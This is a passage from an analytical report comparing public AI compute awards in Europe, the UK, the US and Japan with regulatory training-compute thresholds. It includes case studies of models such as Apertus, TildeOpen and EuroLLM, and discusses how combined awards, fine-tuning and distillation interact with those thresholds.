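Coles and colleagues attribute the early losses to other users' jobs slowing the shared storage, a GPU driver bug that made performance unpredictable, and an operating system fault that crashed nodes. A defect in an Nvidia software library also made large jobs almost certain to fail at startup. The engineers fixed or worked around all of these problems, but hardware still failed every few hours. They saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, or about every 24 minutes at full scale, so a crash set the run back by at most that long plus the time to restart. Each job also queued the next one, so the run could continue past the machine's 48-hour limit on jobs.

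Using more GPUs had a cost too. Each GPU did about 80% as much work in a 4,096-GPU job as in a 32-GPU one.

The team tested its main design choices on models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, and its method for limiting memorisation on models of up to 8 billion. The experiments that Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe used roughly 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP in total, only 0.4% of the compute used for the main run. They must have run others that they do not describe.

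The Apertus team switched its smaller model, Apertus 8B, to 8-bit arithmetic partway through training, which made training 26% faster. After 300 billion tokens the model's error rose sharply, and the team went back to the version it had saved before the switch. At the reported speed, the discarded training had used about 9,500 GPU-hours, about as much as a British Gateway award provides.

Preparing the data used little time on the main GPUs. Tokenizing the text took about 60 node-hours but slowed storage for everyone else. The team did much of its other data processing on a separate group of older A100s.

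### TildeOpen on LUMI

The Latvian company Tilde was one of the four winners of the Large AI Grand Challenge, the 2024 competition that preceded the Frontier AI Grand Challenge. CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced* reports that the competition drew 94 proposals and that the winners shared 8 million GPU-hours. The prize for each winner on LUMI was 2 million GPU-hours and up to €250,000, according to AI-BOOST's *Large AI Grand Challenge*.

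Tilde used its computing time to train TildeOpen, a model with 30 billion parameters for 34 European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) reports 2 trillion training tokens and about 1.5 million GPU-hours. The final run therefore took 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP and used three-quarters of the prize. How Tilde spent the other 500,000 GPU-hours is not public.

Utilisation depends on whether a GPU means a whole MI250X or one of its two chips. Bergmanis and colleagues state that they used 768 GPUs, but they split the work 8 ways in one dimension and 192 in another, which makes 1,536 devices, or two per GPU. The 768 must therefore be whole MI250Xs. The GPU-hours probably also count whole MI250Xs, as LUMI's billing does, in which case the run lasted 81 days at 17% utilisation. If they count individual chips, it lasted 41 days at 35%.

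Forecasts based on the size of an award can overstate the compute used to train a model. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024) estimated that Tilde's 2 million GPU-hours would provide 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than its figure for OpenAI's GPT-3.5. It multiplied the hours by the MI250X's full 16-bit peak, which assumed that Tilde would use every hour for one run at 100% utilisation. The finished model took about an eighth of the forecast compute, which is close to the amount used for GPT-3.

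### EuroLLM, LLM-jp-4 and Hubble

EuroLLM, a project of European universities and companies, received 1.68 million GPU-hours on MareNostrum 5 through Extreme Scale Access. That is 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP at the reference conversion. The project planned three models, with 1.7, 9 and 22 billion parameters. According to *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the largest has 22.6 billion parameters and was trained on about 4 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a quarter of the award's nominal compute.

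The GPU-hours used to train the 22-billion-parameter model are not public. The run would have needed about 380,000 GPU-hours at 40% utilisation or 760,000 at 20%, which is between 23% and 45% of the award. EuroLLM's 9-billion-parameter model, trained on 400 H100s with a similar number of tokens, took another 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The project also had two smaller EuroHPC awards, so the 22-billion-parameter model used a smaller share of the project's total public compute than of this award.

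In Japan, the National Institute of Informatics (NII) trained its LLM-jp-4 models on ABCI 3.0. One is a standard model with 8 billion parameters, and the other is a mixture-of-experts model with 32 billion, about 3.8 billion of them active per token, according to NII's *LLM研究開発センター(LLMC)の研究紹介*. ABCI's summary of the project gives about 11.7 trillion training tokens. Training the 8-billion-parameter model took 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP, and training the 32-billion-parameter model took 2.7 × 10^23.

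Training both models at 40% utilisation would have taken about 590,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to 550,000 points, or 120 million yen at the 2024 price. The number of points NII bought is not public. Its project began in April 2025, four months before ABCI restricted purchases.

The best American example is *Hubble*, a NAIRR-supported set of models for studying memorisation. The largest have 8 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens, which comes to 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP each.

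| Model | Machine | Award, GPU-hours | Final run, GPU-hours | Model's FLOP | Award's FLOP at 40% | Award ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Alps | Not public | 6 million | 6.7 × 10^24 | – | – |
| TildeOpen 30B | LUMI | 2 million | 1.5 million | 3.6 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.1 |
| EuroLLM-22B | MareNostrum 5 | 1.68 million | 380,000–760,000 (estimate) | 5.4 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 4.4 |
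| LLM-jp-4 8B | ABCI 3.0 | Not public | 400,000 (estimate) | 5.6 × 10^23 | – | – |
| Hubble 8B | Nvidia DGX Cloud | 200,000 | Not public | 2.4 × 10^22 | 9 × 10^22 | 3.7 |

The three ratios are similar but have different causes. Tilde put most of its award into one model and lost compute mainly through low utilisation, while EuroLLM and Hubble divided their awards among several models. At these ratios, a project would need an award of 21 to 31 million Hopper GPU-hours to train a model with 10^25 FLOP. A team that focused on one model as much as the Apertus team did would need about 13 million, plus hours for tests.

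### A European award above 10^25 FLOP

EuroHPC has already made one AI award that nominally exceeds the EU threshold. In 2024 it gave 2.2 million node-hours on MareNostrum 5 to EuroLingua-GPT, a project of the German consortium OpenGPT-X and AI Sweden, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroLingua GPT*. idw's *8.8 million GPU hours for multilingual LLMs* (2024) reports the same award in GPU-hours and lists it as Extreme Scale Access. At the reference conversion, the award is 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than AuroraGPT's award for 2026.

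The award equals 22% of the GPU partition's annual capacity, or about half of EuroHPC's probable share. EuroHPC's advertised range of up to 3 million node-hours for Extreme Scale Access may therefore apply to GPU machines.

EuroLingua-GPT's award of 8.8 million GPU-hours happens to match the Apertus developers' estimate for repeating their training run, including overheads. If EuroLingua-GPT had used the whole award to train one model as efficiently as Apertus, the run would have taken about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, below the 10^25 threshold. The project instead planned an extensive study of how data quality affects multilingual models, which normally takes many smaller runs. It does not appear to have produced a model near 10^25 FLOP.

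### The largest runs of 2026

Among models released in 2026, LLM-jp-4 8B and EuroLLM-22B appear to have had the largest documented public training runs, at about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP each. Each run used less than a tenth of the compute used to train Apertus, and much of the computing for the two runs probably took place in 2025.

Larger models are on the way. NII is developing a version of LLM-jp-4 whose name suggests a standard 32-billion-parameter design. Training it on the same number of tokens would take about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly what 32 ABCI nodes could supply over the nine months of the Frontier program. EuroLLM has a new award of 2 million GPU-hours on JUPITER, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty with the launch of EuroLLM-22B*. The award would supply at most 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the team wants to add speech, images and video.

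The biggest allocation belongs to OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European institutions, companies and computing centres. OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced more than 10 million GPU-hours across LUMI, Leonardo, MareNostrum 5 and JUPITER. Depending on how EuroHPC divides them among the machines, 10 million GPU-hours would provide between 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP (all on Leonardo) and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP (all on Hopper chips). A single training run could normally use only the share on one machine.

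### What 10^24 FLOP achieves

*EuroLLM-22B* compares several of these models with others on the same tests. The table adds estimates of training compute, based on approximate token counts published by the other models' developers. MMLU covers general knowledge, GPQA Diamond graduate-level science, MATH-500 school and early university mathematics, and HumanEval short programming tasks.

| Model | Training FLOP | MMLU | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 | HumanEval |
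|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-22B | 5.4 × 10^23 | 69.8 | 26.8 | 54.5 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (Alibaba) | 7 × 10^23 | 85.0 | 58.6 | 89.7 | 75.0 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B (Ai2) | 1.1 × 10^24 | 80.1 | 36.0 | 85.7 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (Meta) | 6.3 × 10^24 | 84.6 | 46.6 | 74.6 | 71.1 |
| Apertus-70B | 6.7 × 10^24 | 67.9 | 21.4 | 42.3 | 44.5 |

OLMo is the best guide to what a model trained with 10^24 FLOP can do, because Ai2, the American non-profit that developed it, publishes its data and methods. It answers most school-level mathematics and simple programming questions correctly, but only about a third of GPQA questions, compared with the quarter expected from guessing.

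Differences in training compute explain little of the ranking. Apertus and Llama have the same number of parameters and nearly the same training compute, yet Llama scores far higher on every test. EuroLLM-22B beats Apertus on all four tests with a twelfth of the compute, though EuroLLM's developers ran the comparison. Much of that gap seems to come from post-training, since Apertus was the stronger of the two before that stage. EuroLLM's developers fine-tuned it on answers from other companies' models, while the Apertus team excluded data without a suitable licence. Alibaba also trained its smaller Qwen3 models on the output of larger ones, so the figure of 7 × 10^23 FLOP understates the compute behind the Qwen3 model's scores.

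Public projects can benefit more directly from compute that others have already used by continuing to train an existing model. According to ABCI's *最先端AIモデルの研究開発*, the Swallow team in Tokyo trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B on another 400 billion tokens, mainly to improve its Japanese. The model activates about 5 billion parameters per token, so this took only 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 9,000 Hopper GPU-hours. MIRI estimates that OpenAI used about 400 times as much compute to train the original model.

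Public models compete best in languages that commercial developers neglect. Bergmanis and colleagues report that, in some less common languages, human evaluators found up to ten times fewer errors in text from TildeOpen than in text from Google's Gemma 2. According to ABCI's summary, LLM-jp-4 8B scored 7.54 on a Japanese conversation test, compared with 7.29 for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

GPT-4o dates from May 2024, however, and frontier models have improved greatly since. OpenAI reported more than 85% on GPQA Diamond for GPT-5 in August 2025, more than twice OLMo's score and four times that of Apertus. Part of the difference comes from compute spent after training, because GPT-5 could reason at length before answering and the models in the table could not in this comparison. The largest known training run, Grok 4's, used about 500 times as much compute as a run of 10^24 FLOP and 75 times as much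 as Apertus.

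## The programs side by side

EuroHPC has the highest stated award ceiling of the four programs, at 4.6 million GPU-hours on MareNostrum 5. This converts to 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 65% of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and 6.5% of the American one. The Swiss team used close to that amount to train Apertus. The UK's highest ceiling is less than a third of EuroHPC's, and the NAIRR pilot and ABCI do not state one.

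The UK ceiling stays below 10^25 FLOP under any plausible conversion, but a fairly optimistic conversion would push the MareNostrum 5 ceiling above it.

### One table for four programs

The figures below assume 40% utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic. A hard ceiling is the most one project may request. ABCI's limit is not a hard ceiling because it applies to each job, and a project can run many jobs one after another. "None stated" means the rules give no maximum, and "not published" means the figure is missing.

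| Program | Measure | FLOP | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot | Typical award (estimate) | about 10^22 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| NAIRR pilot | Award ceiling | None stated | – | – |
| NAIRR pilot | Pool, 2024 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 13% | 1.3% |
| NAIRR pilot | Largest machine for a year (Horizon) | 1.3 × 10^26 | 1,300% | 130% |
| EuroHPC | Typical AI for Science award | 1.6 × 10^23 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
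| EuroHPC | Top of the general Large Scale range, on Hopper | 3.4 × 10^24 | 34% | 3.4% |
| EuroHPC | Hard ceiling on MareNostrum 5 | 6.5 × 10^24 | 65% | 6.5% |
| EuroHPC | Yearly pool for AI (estimate) | up to 1.3 × 10^26 | 1,300% | 130% |
| EuroHPC | Largest machine for a year (JUPITER) | 2.9 × 10^26 | 2,900% | 290% |
| UK AIRR | Typical award (estimate) | 1.4–2.8 × 10^22 | 0.14–0.28% | 0.01–0.03% |
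| UK AIRR | Hard ceiling, AI Open Access | 2 × 10^24 | 20% | 2% |
| UK AIRR | Pool, AI Open Access | 1.1 × 10^25 | 110% | 11% |
| UK AIRR | Largest machine for a year (Isambard-AI) | 6.8 × 10^25 | 680% | 68% |
| ABCI 3.0 | Typical purchase | Not published | – | – |
| ABCI 3.0 | Award ceiling | None stated | – | – |
| ABCI 3.0 | Job limit | 2.4 × 10^23 | 2.4% | 0.24% |
| ABCI 3.0 | Pool | Not published | – | – |
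| ABCI 3.0 | Whole machine for a year | 7.6 × 10^25 | 760% | 76% |

The pools are not directly comparable. The NAIRR figure is what CSET found had gone to AI projects by June 2024, and the UK figure is the budget of a single call. The EuroHPC figure covers a full year. It is half of the 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP that the four largest GPU machines could perform, multiplied by 55%, the total of the AI quotas in EuroHPC's access policy. This is the only pool larger than the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but no single machine's share is large enough for a training run of that size.

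Horizon's figure overstates the compute NAIRR provides, because the machine is very new and NAIRR projects get only part of its time. The equivalent figure for Vista, the largest machine before Horizon, is 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

### What falls near each threshold

Entry-level awards are close to 10^22 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would start to require approval for a training run. A EuroHPC Playground award is just below that level. A UK Gateway award is just above it, as is a purchase of 10,000 ABCI points, the amount ABCI calls large. A team with any of these allocations would need approval only if it used nearly all of its compute to train one model, which beginners seldom do.

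Medium awards are around 10^23 FLOP, the European Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model. They include the median AI for Science award, the UK's Innovator ceiling of 2.1 × 10^23 and the 200,000 A100 GPU-hours awarded for *Hubble*. One maximum-size ABCI job is in the same range.

The largest stated ceilings are all between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Teams with such awards could train a model that MIRI's draft would prohibit, while the AI Act would not presume that it poses systemic risk. The two thresholds are far apart because they serve different purposes. A commenter on MIRI's post suggested that political feasibility, not safety analysis, had determined the existing legal thresholds. One of the post's writers agreed and said the team had concentrated on safety.

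No award from the standard AI calls exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The larger awards, such as the 8.8 million GPU-hours that EuroLingua-GPT received, came through a program for very large science projects. To reach the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, EuroHPC would have to raise its MareNostrum 5 ceiling about fifteenfold, and the UK would have to raise its Open Access ceiling fiftyfold.

### Utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic

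The next table recalculates the three stated ceilings under other assumptions, all for Hopper chips. The last two rows assume 8-bit arithmetic, in which Hopper's peak speed is 1,979 teraFLOP/s, twice its 16-bit peak of 989.

| Assumption | FLOP per GPU-hour | UK, 1.4 million GPU-hours | EuroHPC, 2.4 million | MareNostrum 5, 4.64 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 20% utilisation | 0.7 × 10^18 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
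| 16-bit, 30% | 1.05 × 10^18 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 4.9 × 10^24 |
| 16-bit, 40% (reference) | 1.4 × 10^18 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 6.5 × 10^24 |
| 16-bit, 50% | 1.75 × 10^18 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 8.1 × 10^24 |
| 8-bit, 40% | 2.8 × 10^18 | 3.9 × 10^24 | 6.7 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 8-bit, 50% | 3.6 × 10^18 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 8.6 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^25 |

At 30% to 50% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, every ceiling is between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. At 20%, the UK ceiling falls almost exactly to MIRI's prohibition threshold of 10^24 FLOP. The Apertus team's estimate implies utilisation close to 20% once failures and downtime are included.

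The upper end can be tested by asking how fast each GPU would have to run for an award to reach 10^25 FLOP. For the UK ceiling, the answer is

10^25 ÷ (1,400,000 × 3,600) ≈ 1,984 teraFLOP/s,

slightly more than Hopper's advertised 8-bit peak. A project with the largest UK award therefore could not reach the EU threshold on Isambard-AI even with perfect efficiency. A project with 2.4 million GPU-hours would need 1,157 teraFLOP/s, which is impossible in 16-bit arithmetic and takes 58% of the peak in 8-bit.

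The case for reaching 10^25 FLOP is weakest for MareNostrum 5. Reaching it with the full 4.64 million GPU-hours would require about 600 teraFLOP/s per GPU, or 60% of the 16-bit peak. The monthly limit in the copy of the call on Granted leaves only 4.07 million GPU-hours usable in a year, which raises the requirement to 683 teraFLOP/s per GPU, or 69% of the 16-bit peak and 35% of the 8-bit peak.

A utilisation of 35% is probably optimistic for 8-bit training, because switching to 8-bit rarely doubles a team's speed. The Apertus team gained only 26% from its short-lived switch. Applying the same gain to the reference conversion gives about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour, practically the same as 16-bit training at 50% utilisation. At that rate, the usable MareNostrum hours would provide 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A team with better 8-bit software could do more, so the highest European ceiling is probably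 below the 10^25 threshold in practice, but not by a safe margin.

### MIRI's chip-time figure

MIRI's own arithmetic uses a much faster rate. Its team states that 16 H100s would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. That is 280,320 GPU-hours, so each one provides

10^24 ÷ (16 × 730 × 24) ≈ 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP,

two and a half times the reference conversion. The post does not show how the team got there, but the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues estimates the cost of training runs on the assumption of 50% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic. Applied to an H100, that assumption gives 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP per hour, which matches. The figure would also fit 16-bit arithmetic at 100% utilisation, but no training run achieves that.

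The rate works out to about 990 teraFLOP/s per GPU, while the Apertus engineers measured 325 in their run on 4,096 GPUs. Part of the difference comes from MIRI's purpose. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, are the largest cluster that the draft would allow outside monitored facilities. MIRI was checking how long someone with that cluster would need to break the ban, so it was prudent to assume a fast and competent violator. At the reference conversion, the same cluster would need five years, and a regulator who relied on that slower rate might underestimate the risk from small clusters. The slower rate is better for predicting what a research group will get out of an award.

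At MIRI's rate, the UK ceiling becomes 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU threshold of 10^25. EuroHPC's 2.4 million GPU-hours become 8.6 × 10^24, so a modest improvement in efficiency would put a project above the threshold. The MareNostrum 5 ceiling is well above it at 1.7 × 10^25, or 1.5 × 10^25 with the monthly limit, but none of the programs comes near 10^26.

The faster rate makes more difference at MIRI's own thresholds because many more awards are close to them. A project would reach the approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP with 2,800 GPU-hours, so a Playground award of 5,000 GPU-hours would exceed it instead of falling short. The prohibition at 10^24 FLOP would begin at 280,000 GPU-hours instead of about 700,000. Two of the awards described earlier would cross it: the 90,000 node-hours that EuroHPC gave to single projects on JUPITER (360,000 GPU-hours, or 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP) and the British company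 Cosine's 500,000 GPU-hours (1.8 × 10^24 FLOP). A treaty that relied on these thresholds would therefore have to specify how to convert GPU-hours to FLOP, or require measurements from each run.

### Why the programs differ

Larger machines do not always have higher award ceilings. MareNostrum 5 has 4,480 H100s, fewer than Isambard-AI's 5,448 GH200s, yet its award ceiling is more than three times as high. A project at the MareNostrum ceiling would use 12% of the GPU partition's time for a year, while one at the UK ceiling would use 3% of Isambard-AI's. ABCI has more GPUs than either, but in August 2025 it limited new groups to about 2,100 GPU-hours.

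Size matters more for the programs as a whole. EuroHPC JU counted 30,324 GPUs in operation in January 2026 and another 27,104 on the way, mostly in JUPITER. The federal machines on NAIRR's list that month had about 2,300 Hopper and A100 GPUs. EuroHPC can give several teams large awards and still have enough compute for the rest, which NAIRR could not have done before Horizon.

Most of the programs also try to keep one project from taking too much. The US Department of Energy caps requests for Frontier and Aurora "to ensure equitable distribution", according to the DOE Office of Science's *ALCC Allocation Request Cap*. In the UK's larger calls, a project could get at most 7.5% of the pool under Innovator, 12.5% under AI for Science and 17.5% under Open Access.

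If the UK kept the 17.5% share, it would need a pool of about 40 million GPU-hours to offer an award of 10^25 FLOP. That is 84% of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year and five times the 8 million in the Open Access budget. The UK therefore falls short of the EU threshold partly for reasons of fairness and partly because of its hardware, since a machine several times larger could support such an award under the same rule.

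EuroHPC is less consistent. According to the Czech National Competence Centre in HPC's table for Regular Access, one project may request 42% of the available node-hours on JUPITER, 64% on Leonardo and all 100,000 on MareNostrum 5's GPUs. These limits do little to spread the time among projects, so the reviewers have to do it. NAIRR also relies on its reviewers. Slides by Dahan and colleagues give its aim as equitable access regardless of an organisation's size, type or funding.

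Demand pushes typical awards down in all four programs because so many applicants start with very little. A 2024 survey of academic AI researchers, cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, found that a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time and that 85% had no budget for cloud computing. A Gateway award roughly doubles such a researcher's capacity for three months, while the median AI for Science award provides nearly 80 GPUs for six months. With 8 million GPU-hours, an agency can support 800 researchers through Gateway-sized awards or about 23 through awards the size of the AI for Science median, depending on whether it gives priority to broad access or larger models.

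Industrial policy, by contrast, favors larger awards, and it probably explains why the European ceilings are so high. EuroHPC lets a company request 2.4 million GPU-hours or more, while a university team in AI for Science can get at most 360,000. The companies are supposed to build products and reduce Europe's dependence on foreign AI. NAIRR has no comparable track, and Granted lists start-ups and small businesses as eligible only if they hold federal grants.

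The UK falls in between. Open Access capped awards at the same level for companies and universities, but start-ups could apply to the Sovereign AI fund instead. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* compares the fund to a venture capital firm. ABCI originally had similar aims for start-ups but has since narrowed its discount.

### Newer chips under an unchanged ceiling

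When a program buys faster chips, a limit set in GPU-hours allows more FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the AMD chips in Zenith and the Blackwell chips in Horizon provide 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour, which equals MIRI's optimistic rate for an H100. Today's Hopper machines need 8-bit arithmetic and good engineering to reach that rate, but their successors will reach it routinely.

| Ceiling, GPU-hours | A100 | Hopper | MI355X or Blackwell |
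|---|---|---|---|
| UK Rapid Access, 20,000 | 9 × 10^21 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7.2 × 10^22 |
| UK AI Open Access, 1.4 million | 6.3 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 |
| EuroHPC Large Scale, 2.4 million | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 8.6 × 10^24 |
| MareNostrum 5, 4.64 million | 2.1 × 10^24 | 6.5 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^25 |

Some of these combinations are hypothetical, because Open Access covered only Isambard-AI, and MareNostrum 5 has only Hopper GPUs. The combinations in the first row are real, because UKRI offers Rapid Access on both Isambard-AI and Zenith.

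The case in the last row could occur. In January 2026 EuroHPC was buying an AI upgrade for MareNostrum 5, along with new AI systems for the sites of Leonardo, LUMI and MeluXina. If the upgrade has Blackwell-class chips and EuroHPC keeps the present ceiling on GPU-hours, a single industrial award could exceed the EU threshold with conventional 16-bit training, without anyone having decided to allow awards of that size. But EuroHPC may well recalculate the ceiling, because the current one appears to be 12 per cent of the existing partition's time. The same percentage of a smaller number of faster GPUs might come to about the same FLOP.

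The UK's 1.4 million GPU-hours would reach 10^25 FLOP on chips with a 16-bit peak of about 5,000 teraFLOP/s, twice the peak of Zenith's chips. Peak speed tripled from the A100 to Hopper and grew by a factor of 2.5 in the following generation, so one more generation would probably be enough.

Programs can prevent this drift by weighting hours according to the chip. AMD's *Node-Hour Estimates*, a guide for applicants to the company's research cluster, assigns each type of node a charge factor. An hour on a node with eight MI350X GPUs counts as 1.4 hours against the award, and an hour on a node with one such GPU counts as 0.175. ABCI could similarly charge more points for a faster node.

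EuroHPC already plans to use performance weights when it buys computing time from the AI Gigafactories, which are much larger, mostly private data centres. It opened the tender for them in July 2026. Under the preliminary terms in EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), each type of chip gets an index score, so bidders' GPU counts and hourly prices can be compared in H100 equivalents. A full-scale site must have at least 75,000 H100 equivalents, enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in four days and 10^26 in 40 at the reference conversion. About 1.1% of such a site's yearly capacity would cover a training run at the EU threshold. EuroHPC has not yet published award sizes for the time it will buy. At that scale, even a small percentage for one project would matter more than the choice between 30% and 50% utilisation.

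## When a model's total compute exceeds its award

An award ceiling limits the computing time one project gets under one call. A model's total compute can exceed that ceiling because a team can combine several awards, continue training a model that someone else released, or train on another model's output. If a company used one EuroHPC award of 2.4 million Hopper GPU-hours to continue training Apertus 70B, the original and additional training would total about 10^25 FLOP.

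### Repeat and combined awards

None of the four programs appears to forbid a second award for the same model. The UK government let an organisation submit any number of Open Access applications, and any university employee at lecturer level could lead an application. Its only rule against combining routes bars small and medium-sized companies from using both Open Access and the Sovereign AI offer.

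EuroHPC JU accepts AI Factory applications all year. It requires a report after each allocation but states no maximum number of allocations, and it has given EuroLLM at least four. NAIRR lets one researcher lead several projects at once, except on Horizon. ABCI users can buy more points until sales close for the year.

The table shows roughly how many maximum awards a team would need at the reference conversion. The last column assumes the team uses the awards one after another and takes the full time allowed for each.

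| Award | FLOP | Awards for 10^25 | Awards for 10^26 | Time to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MareNostrum 5 ceiling | 6.5 × 10^24 | 2 | 15 | 2 years |
| TACC's Horizon call | 3.6 × 10^24 | 3 | 28 | 18 months |
| EuroHPC Large Scale, 2.4 million GPU-hours | 3.4 × 10^24 | 3 | 29 | 3 years |
| UK AI Open Access | 2 × 10^24 | 5 | 50 | 5 years |
| EuroHPC AI for Science on JUPITER | 5 × 10^23 | 20 | 200 | 10 years |
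| UK Gateway | 1.4 × 10^22 | 700 | 7,000 | 175 years |

Moving a run from one award to the next is technically simple. The team loads its last checkpoint under the second award, on another machine if necessary. A checkpoint for a 70-billion-parameter model is about a terabyte. Simultaneous awards are harder to pool, because a host normally counts each job against one project's award. A team can still divide the work, for example by pretraining under one award and post-training under another.

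Getting the awards is harder. Suppose a British university had submitted five Open Access applications for the same model, each requesting 1.4 million GPU-hours. If each had an independent 50% chance of success, all five would succeed about 3% of the time. Assessors also score novelty, and each application lists everyone who will use the machine, so UKRI could easily notice that the five projects had the same team.

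Using awards in sequence is also slow compared with progress in training methods. Even at six months each, five Open Access awards would take two and a half years. If the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, it would fall about sixteenfold in that time. A third of the last award would then be enough to train a model as capable as the one the team had planned to train with all five.

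Dividing the awards among partners would not reduce the compute total that counts toward the legal thresholds. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) usually treat the coordinator of a consortium that releases a model as the provider, though the consortium itself may be the provider. Either way, all the compute that trained the model counts. New York's law defines a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert, so universities that train a model together could count as one developer.

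### Building on an existing model

Most public projects cannot train a model with 10^25 FLOP, but they can download one. Take a project with 10^23 FLOP, or about 70,000 Hopper GPU-hours, that continues training Llama 3.1-405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The project could train it on

10^23 ÷ (6 × 4.05 × 10^11) ≈ 41 billion tokens,

which might noticeably improve its Welsh or its knowledge of medical records. The new training adds less than 0.3% to the compute behind the model.

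| Rules | Result for this project | New training that would change the result |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The project is not the provider of a new model | More than 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| California and New York | The model's total is below 10^26, so it is not a frontier model | More than 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP for the model to qualify |
| MIRI draft treaty | The run probably needs approval and monitoring | More than 10^24 FLOP, which the treaty would prohibit |

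The project therefore has no duties as a provider or frontier developer under the laws in force, but MIRI's draft treaty would require it to get permission first. The results differ because the EU compares the new training with the old, the American states add the two together, and the draft treaty appears to count only the new run.

The European Commission chose a relative limit to treat those who modify large and small models equally. The number of parameters usually stays the same when a team continues training a model, so the ratio of new to old compute equals the ratio of new to old tokens. Llama 3.1-405B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so it would reach the one-third limit after about 5 trillion new ones.

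Once a modifier does become a provider, the original's compute counts towards the 10^25 threshold. The guidelines include the compute behind any existing weights (a model's trained parameters) that a developer uses as a starting point. In the Apertus example, the total would be

6.7 × 10^24 + 3.4 × 10^24 ≈ 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP.

The new training is half as large as the original, so the company would be the provider of a new model, and the AI Act would presume that the model poses systemic risk. This assumes 40% utilisation. At the 32% that the Apertus team achieved, the award would provide 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and the total would be 9.5 × 10^24, below the 10^25 threshold. At 40%, the company would also need about 8 trillion more tokens of useful text. Such a project would be unusual, but one standard award could provide enough compute for it.

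The one-third rule leaves a gap for models just below the threshold. If a model took more than 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, another team can take its total past 10^25 by adding less than a third, without becoming its provider under the rule. A chain of teams could start lower. Suppose a model took 5 × 10^24 FLOP and three unrelated teams extend it in turn, each adding 30% to the total so far:

5 × 10^24 × 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

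The largest of the three additions is about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than the compute in a 2.4-million-hour award on Hopper chips. If each team compares its addition with the training compute of the model it received, no addition exceeds one-third of that compute.

The gap may be smaller in practice. The one-third figure is only indicative. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the guidelines are not legally binding and that each case needs its own assessment. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk without receiving a notification.

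Under the final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as in California, a team that made a small addition to an open model already above 10^26 FLOP would produce another frontier model but would apparently not be a frontier developer.

Deciding whether to count inherited compute is harder for a treaty. If the treaty counted it, even minor fine-tuning of any model above 10^24 FLOP would be banned, including many models already in use. If it counted only the new run, teams could start from models far stronger than any they could lawfully train from scratch. Scher and colleagues worry that someone will find a way to get much more out of fine-tuning, because it could happen with little warning. That is one reason their draft restricts research as well as compute.

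### Distillation and synthetic data

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", often on text generated by the teacher, which is a form of synthetic data. The student benefits from the teacher's training but contains none of its weights, so rules about inherited weights do not cover it.

Suppose a project uses Llama 3.1-405B to write 1 trillion tokens and trains an 8-billion-parameter student on them. Writing the text takes two operations per parameter per token, because only the forward pass is needed:

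2 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^12) ≈ 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

Training the student model takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) = 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, so the project would use 17 times as much compute for the data as for the student.

| What the total includes | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 4.8 × 10^22 |
| Training the student and writing the data | 8.6 × 10^23 |
| Training the student, writing the data and training the teacher | 3.9 × 10^25 |

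For the same student, the highest total is about 800 times the lowest. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider checking its model against the 10^25 threshold uses the middle figure if the synthetic data is private and the lowest if it is public, because public synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. In both cases the provider leaves out the teacher's training, even if the same developer trained the teacher.

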